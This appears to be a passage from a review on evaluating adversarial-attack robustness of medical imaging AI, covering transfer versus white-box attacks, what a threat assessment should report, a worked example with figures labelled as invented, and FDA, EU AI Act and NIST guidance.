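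In brain MRI, Deem and colleagues found that the gap between white-box and transfer success on one target model ranged from almost zero to more than 20 points depending on the surrogate, so a single figure for MRI would hide that variation.

Segmentation models, which outline an organ or tumour instead of naming a disease, need a different definition of success. In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) attacked models on ten CT and MRI tasks. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the Dice score below half the task's average on unattacked images. The Dice score is 1 when the predicted outline matches the true one exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. The threshold would be 0.45 for an organ with an average of 0.90 and 0.20 for a tumour with an average of 0.40, so equal success rates can describe outlines of very different accuracy.

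Daza and colleagues ran white-box and query attacks but no transfer attacks. They found plain PGD much weaker than AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size. The Dice score, averaged over perturbation budgets, was 0.48 under PGD and 0.30 under AutoPGD. A segmentation study that used plain PGD for its white-box result could therefore understate the transfer gap considerably.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *SegTrans* that existing attacks on everyday photographs often transfer poorly between segmentation models, which they attribute partly to how the models use context from the whole image. Their method raised transfer success by 8.55% on average over the best earlier methods. Medical segmentation might behave similarly, but this is uncertain because organs appear in much more predictable positions than objects in street scenes.

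In ultrasound, the scanner is another source of variation. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* tested two attacks that exploit speckle (the grainy texture of ultrasound) and other fine texture, which vary with the manufacturer, the probe and the processing software. The images came from one institution, so the attacks may work differently on images from other machines.

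### Separating image type from study design

Even within the study by Bortsova and colleagues, the three tasks differed in several ways that could affect transfer.

| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per image | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Image size in pixels | 512 × 512 | 256 × 256 | Small patches |
| Images for training and validation | 39,030 | 43,657 | 147,456 |
| Gain in AUROC from pretraining | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
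| Visibility at ε = 0.02, by eye | Almost imperceptible | Subtle but visible | Almost imperceptible |
| Similarity to the original (SSIM), FGSM at ε = 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Dataset size may explain one apparent difference between image types. Halving the surrogate's training set weakened attacks a lot on retinal photographs but not at all on lymph node images. But the halved lymph node set still had 73,728 images, nearly twice as many as the full retinal set.

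Matching attacks by visibility instead of ε can change the comparison even more. At ε = 0.02, transferred FGSM left randomly initialised networks with almost the same AUROC on X-rays (0.55) and lymph nodes (0.56). X-rays fell to an SSIM of about 0.95 at this ε, but lymph node images did not reach that level until ε = 0.06, where their AUROC was 0.33. Lymph node images therefore look far easier to attack at equal SSIM, even though the two types look about equally vulnerable at equal ε. SSIM is a doubtful measure of visibility here, because it was lowest for the retinal images, while the researchers found the X-ray changes easiest to see.

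A study could separate these explanations by using several tasks for each type of image, such as pneumothorax, effusion and an enlarged heart on X-rays. With only one task per type, researchers cannot separate the effect of the image type from the effect of the disease. All tasks should have a single yes-or-no answer and the same image size, number of training images and share of diseased patients. The researchers would train the same architectures on every task, with and without pretraining and with several random seeds, and run white-box and transfer attacks over a range of budgets. They would then compare image types both at equal ε and at the budget where specialists in a blinded test begin to notice the change. If tasks within one type differ as much as tasks from different types, image type is not a useful predictor of transfer.

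A smaller experiment could test the pretraining hypothesis. Pretraining usually helps more when training images are scarce, so researchers could shrink the training set for one retinal task in steps, which would vary the benefit of pretraining without changing the type of image. Bortsova and colleagues used small training sets, but they also switched to training the surrogates on images from other patients, which weakens transfer by itself. In the new experiment, the target and surrogate would have to be trained on the same images at every step.

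## Writing the threat assessment

Transfer success varies so much with the surrogate model, training data and type of image that results for one product are a poor guide to results for another. A threat assessment reports a test of one product and explains who could change its answers, how often they would succeed, and what kind of errors would result.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers first ask whether users might have a motive to manipulate the output and whether those users could alter the input undetected. If both answers are yes, they recommend protective measures, especially if the system affects clinical or financial decisions. A model that helps decide what an insurer pays would probably be such a system.

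### What to report

1. The attacker's goal. Besides the type of error the attacker wants, it matters whether the attacker has to change the result for one particular patient or would be satisfied with any few patients out of hundreds. A 20% success rate is a poor prospect for the first attacker and may be plenty for the second.
2. The access level. The assessment should state whether the attacker has the weights, architecture, training data or query access, and how many queries. The label *black-box* is not enough, since its meaning varies between papers, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also notes.
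3. Whether the attacker can alter the image that reaches the model. Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the altered image goes straight into the network, but a real product may crop, resize or compress it first, which can weaken the attack. If the camera signs each photograph digitally and the product checks the signature, someone who can only alter files on the hospital network cannot deliver the attack at all, however well it works in the laboratory.
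4. Every surrogate tried, what it shared with the target, and its result. Ghamizi and colleagues ask researchers to state what they assume about the target's training data and how the surrogate's data relate to it. Cox and Bunzel argue that no test can cover every possible transfer attack. If six surrogates fail, the assessment should therefore say that these six failed, and not that attacks do not transfer.
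5. The attack settings, including the algorithm, loss, number and size of steps, and random starts. Without them, readers can't tell a robust model from a badly run attack. Bortsova and colleagues found that many medical studies had not tuned their settings and some had not reported them all. A longer computing time is not evidence of protection. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out, a model is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.
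6. The perturbation budget in grey levels, and how the testers judged visibility. Bortsova and colleagues recommend including full-size or enlarged images so that readers can look for themselves. If a technician views every image before the model does, a visible change may give the attack away. If nobody does, a larger budget may be realistic.
7. Clean accuracy and the effect of control noise, both on the same images. Without these, errors that the model makes anyway can look like successful attacks.
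8. The success rate at each access level, with the number of images, the denominator and a confidence interval. A single combined rate would depend on how many attacks of each type the testers happened to run.
9. The direction of the errors. Ghamizi and colleagues distinguish between missing a disease and mistaking it for another, and note that confusing two diseases does less harm if they need similar treatment. In screening, a false alarm usually leads to another examination, while a missed disease may go untreated until the next visit.

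### Serving two purposes with one report

Carlini and colleagues wrote their recommendations mainly for researchers who want to know how badly a defended model can fail. Bortsova and colleagues added recommendations for estimating the robustness of real systems, where attackers are unlikely to know everything about the system.

| Choice | Carlini and colleagues: the worst case | Bortsova and colleagues: a realistic estimate |
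|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything about the model and its defence | No weights, and perhaps no knowledge of the architecture, training data or starting weights |
| Surrogates | As similar to the target as possible, with the same training data | Several, which differ from the target in known ways |
| Perturbation budget | A range that extends until the attack always succeeds | The largest change that stays within a stated limit, such as visibility |
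| Attack settings | Adapted to the defence, with enough steps that doubling them doesn't help | Tuned to the type of image |
| Publication | Code and trained models | In a private test of a commercial product, the attacks and settings can stay confidential |

The two approaches can share most of their experiments. Both need a transfer attack from a close surrogate, which Carlini and colleagues use to check the white-box result for gradient masking and Bortsova and colleagues use to represent a well-informed attacker who lacks the weights. A single graph of success against perturbation budget can also serve both purposes if the testers mark the point at which people begin to notice the change.

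Carlini and colleagues advise testers to combine their attacks image by image, counting a success if any attack works on that image. This is fair for a white-box attacker, who can try every attack on a private copy of the model and submit whichever one works. An attacker without the model cannot check which attack works before submitting, so combining ten transfer attacks this way would overstate what a single submission could achieve. For transfer, testers should choose one attack in advance, using separate images.

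Researchers also disagree about the minimum knowledge a threat model should give an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends at least query access and knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm. The attackers that Bortsova and colleagues simulated had no query access, and some did not know the architecture. A report can include both kinds of attacker, as long as it doesn't present results for the less informed ones as proof that a defence works.

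Publishing the full details of an attack test would be a mistake for some products. If a vendor released the weights of a commercial diagnostic model so that others could check the test, anyone could run a white-box attack on the model. The vendor could instead give the full details to regulators and hospital security staff in confidence, and publish only the access levels, counts, perturbation budget and visibility test.

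### An example with invented figures

Suppose a vendor tests a model that uses a retinal photograph to decide whether to refer a patient for diabetic retinopathy. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The test set has 1,087 photographs, one per patient. The model classifies 1,000 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92.0%. The vendor attacks only those 1,000, of which 400 show disease that needs referral and 600 do not. The attacks can change each pixel by up to 2 grey levels out of 255, measured in the saved file. In a blinded test, specialists looked at pairs of original and altered photographs and identified the altered one 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

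The white-box row combines several attacks image by image. Each transfer row reports the strongest surrogate of its type, chosen using separate photographs.

| What the attacker has (invented data) | Answers changed, out of 1,000 | 95% interval | Disease missed, out of 400 | False alarms, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 985 (98.5%) | 97.5% to 99.1% | 392 (98.0%) | 593 (98.8%) |
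| The architecture and training data | 620 (62.0%) | 59.0% to 65.0% | 130 (32.5%) | 490 (81.7%) |
| Similar data only | 210 (21.0%) | 18.6% to 23.6% | 18 (4.5%) | 192 (32.0%) |
| Public models only | 40 (4.0%) | 3.0% to 5.4% | 3 (0.8%) | 37 (6.2%) |
| Control noise, no attack | 12 (1.2%) | 0.7% to 2.1% | 2 (0.5%) | 10 (1.7%) |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which still works when a rate is close to 0% or 100%:

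$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of images and $z$ is 1.96.

The transfer gap is 36.5 points for an attacker with the architecture and training data, 77.5 points for one with similar data, and 94.5 points for one with only public models. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives much less protection against a former employee who kept the training data than against a stranger.

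The last two columns show that an attacker with similar data can cause a false alarm for about a third of healthy patients but can hide disease in fewer than one in twenty patients who have it, a difference that the overall rates don't show. With only public models, the attack hid disease in 3 of 400 photographs and control noise hid it in 2, so the test gives no real evidence that this attacker can hide disease. The test does not rule this out either, because with 400 photographs the true rate could be as high as about 2.2%.

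The intervals leave out the variation between surrogates. If the vendor had tried six surrogates trained on similar data and their success rates had ranged from 7% to 21%, a seventh could easily have exceeded 23.6%, the top of the interval.

The table also has no row for query attacks. The vendor might justify this by saying it offers no public service, but hospital staff may be able to run as many photographs through the model as they like. The vendor should either test that case or say that it did not.

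A newspaper could use these figures to write:

> Invisible changes fool eye-screening AI 98.5% of the time

The number is correct, but most readers would assume that any hacker could do this. The vendor could mislead in the other direction by writing that the model "resists 96% of outside attacks", which is true only of attackers limited to public models. An accurate headline would be longer:

> Barely visible changes reversed 98.5% of an eye-screening model's correct answers for attackers with its weights, and 4% to 62% for attackers without them

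### Why a success rate is not a probability of harm

The 98.5% in the example assumes that someone has the weights, wants to attack, and can get an altered photograph to the model. For a patient to come to harm, the wrong answer must also get past any later checks and affect the patient's care. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{delivery}\mid\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{wrong answer}\mid\text{delivery}) \times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{wrong answer})$$

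The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor assumes the earlier steps have happened. The vendor's test estimates only the third factor, and only for one access level at a time.

Multiplying the success rate by a guessed chance of attack gives an estimate no more reliable than the guess. Suppose a screening programme handles 100,000 photographs a year, and someone guesses that an attacker with the weights will alter one in 10,000. That gives 9.85 wrong answers a year. A guess of one in 1,000 gives 98.5, and one in a million gives about 0.1. The success rate is accurate to about a percentage point, but nobody knows which of these guesses is closest, so the decimals in 9.85 are meaningless.

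Attackers also choose their targets, so an average over random images is misleading. In the example, a dishonest clinic with similar data could submit photographs of 100 healthy patients and expect about 32 false referrals. With the same access, someone who needed to hide disease in a particular patient would have about a 4.5% chance of success. An attacker with the weights can do better than the published average by testing each altered photograph on a private copy of the model and sending only those that work.

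The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also advises against estimating security risk in this way. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) says that manufacturers cannot quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling, and recommends instead that they assess exploitability, meaning how readily someone could use a weakness. Before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a more moderate assessment. In the retinal example, the white-box row would support the first option, and the transfer rows could help support the second.

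The word "risk" can also cause confusion here. Cox and Bunzel propose regression models to quantify the risk of transferred attacks, but a prediction of how often attacks transfer is an estimate of their success, not of how often anyone will attack.

Hospitals and vendors still have to consider how likely attacks are when they decide which defences are worth using. They can avoid guessing by calculating how many attacks would justify a defence. Carlini and colleagues note that even a small loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are very unlikely and errors are not very serious. Suppose a defence lowers the retinal model's clean accuracy by 2 percentage points. With 100,000 patients a year, that means 2,000 extra wrong answers annually, even without an attacker. If the defence stopped every white-box attack and all errors were equally harmful, it would break even at about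 2,030 attempted attacks a year ($2{,}000/0.985$). The hospital can then judge whether that many attacks are plausible. The threshold would be lower if attackers caused worse errors than the defence did.

### What official bodies ask for

#### United States

The FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance in February 2026. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires manufacturers of "cyber devices", which include many connected devices with software, to have processes that provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

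The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model and a separate security risk assessment. The threat model should state its assumptions about where the device will operate. One example in the guidance is to assume that hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can alter, drop or replay data sent across them. For an imaging model, this implies assuming that an attacker could alter an image on its way to the model, unless the manufacturer can show that a control prevents it.

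The FDA also asks manufacturers to show how the threat model, risk assessment and tests connect. For adversarial tests, manufacturers could match each access level in the threat model to a row of results or give a reason for leaving it out. They should also assess third-party software, and it would make sense to include any open model weights the product uses.

An assessment can also go out of date. According to the FDA, if a tester has exploited a weakness, real attackers are likely to get better at exploiting it over the device's lifetime. The report should therefore give the model version and test date, and list the events that would require a new test, such as a leak of the weights or a much stronger published transfer attack.

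The recommendations on threat modelling and risk assessment do not mention white-box or transfer attacks. The guidance covers cybersecurity testing in a separate section, which manufacturers should consult before choosing a test plan.

A second document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, deals specifically with AI. The FDA issued it as a draft in January 2025, labelled "Not for Implementation". It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* lists the AI risks that manufacturers of cyber devices should address under the draft. They include model evasion, which covers adversarial images, and model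 stealing, which could give an attacker the weights or a close copy.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to AAMI CR515:2025 for more detailed guidance on threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning.

#### European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model fail, and the article names adversarial examples. It does not require a white-box or transfer test or set a maximum attack success rate.

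AI medical devices generally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess them. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 would apply to these devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the current text of the Act to see which date applies.

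Cox and Bunzel write that compliance now requires organisations to quantify adversarial risk. This claim goes further than Article 15, which does not specify how a provider should demonstrate robustness. A table of success rates by access level would be reasonable evidence, but an assessor could still reject the product.

#### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. It classifies attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers white-box and black-box evasion, and lists transfer attacks under black-box evasion. The taxonomy is voluntary and provides shared terms, but it does not prescribe a test or set a pass mark.

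A manufacturer can use the NIST terms to make a report easier to compare with others, but the terms are not detailed enough on their own. In the retinal example, "black-box" would cover all three transfer attackers, whose success rates ranged from 4% to 62%.
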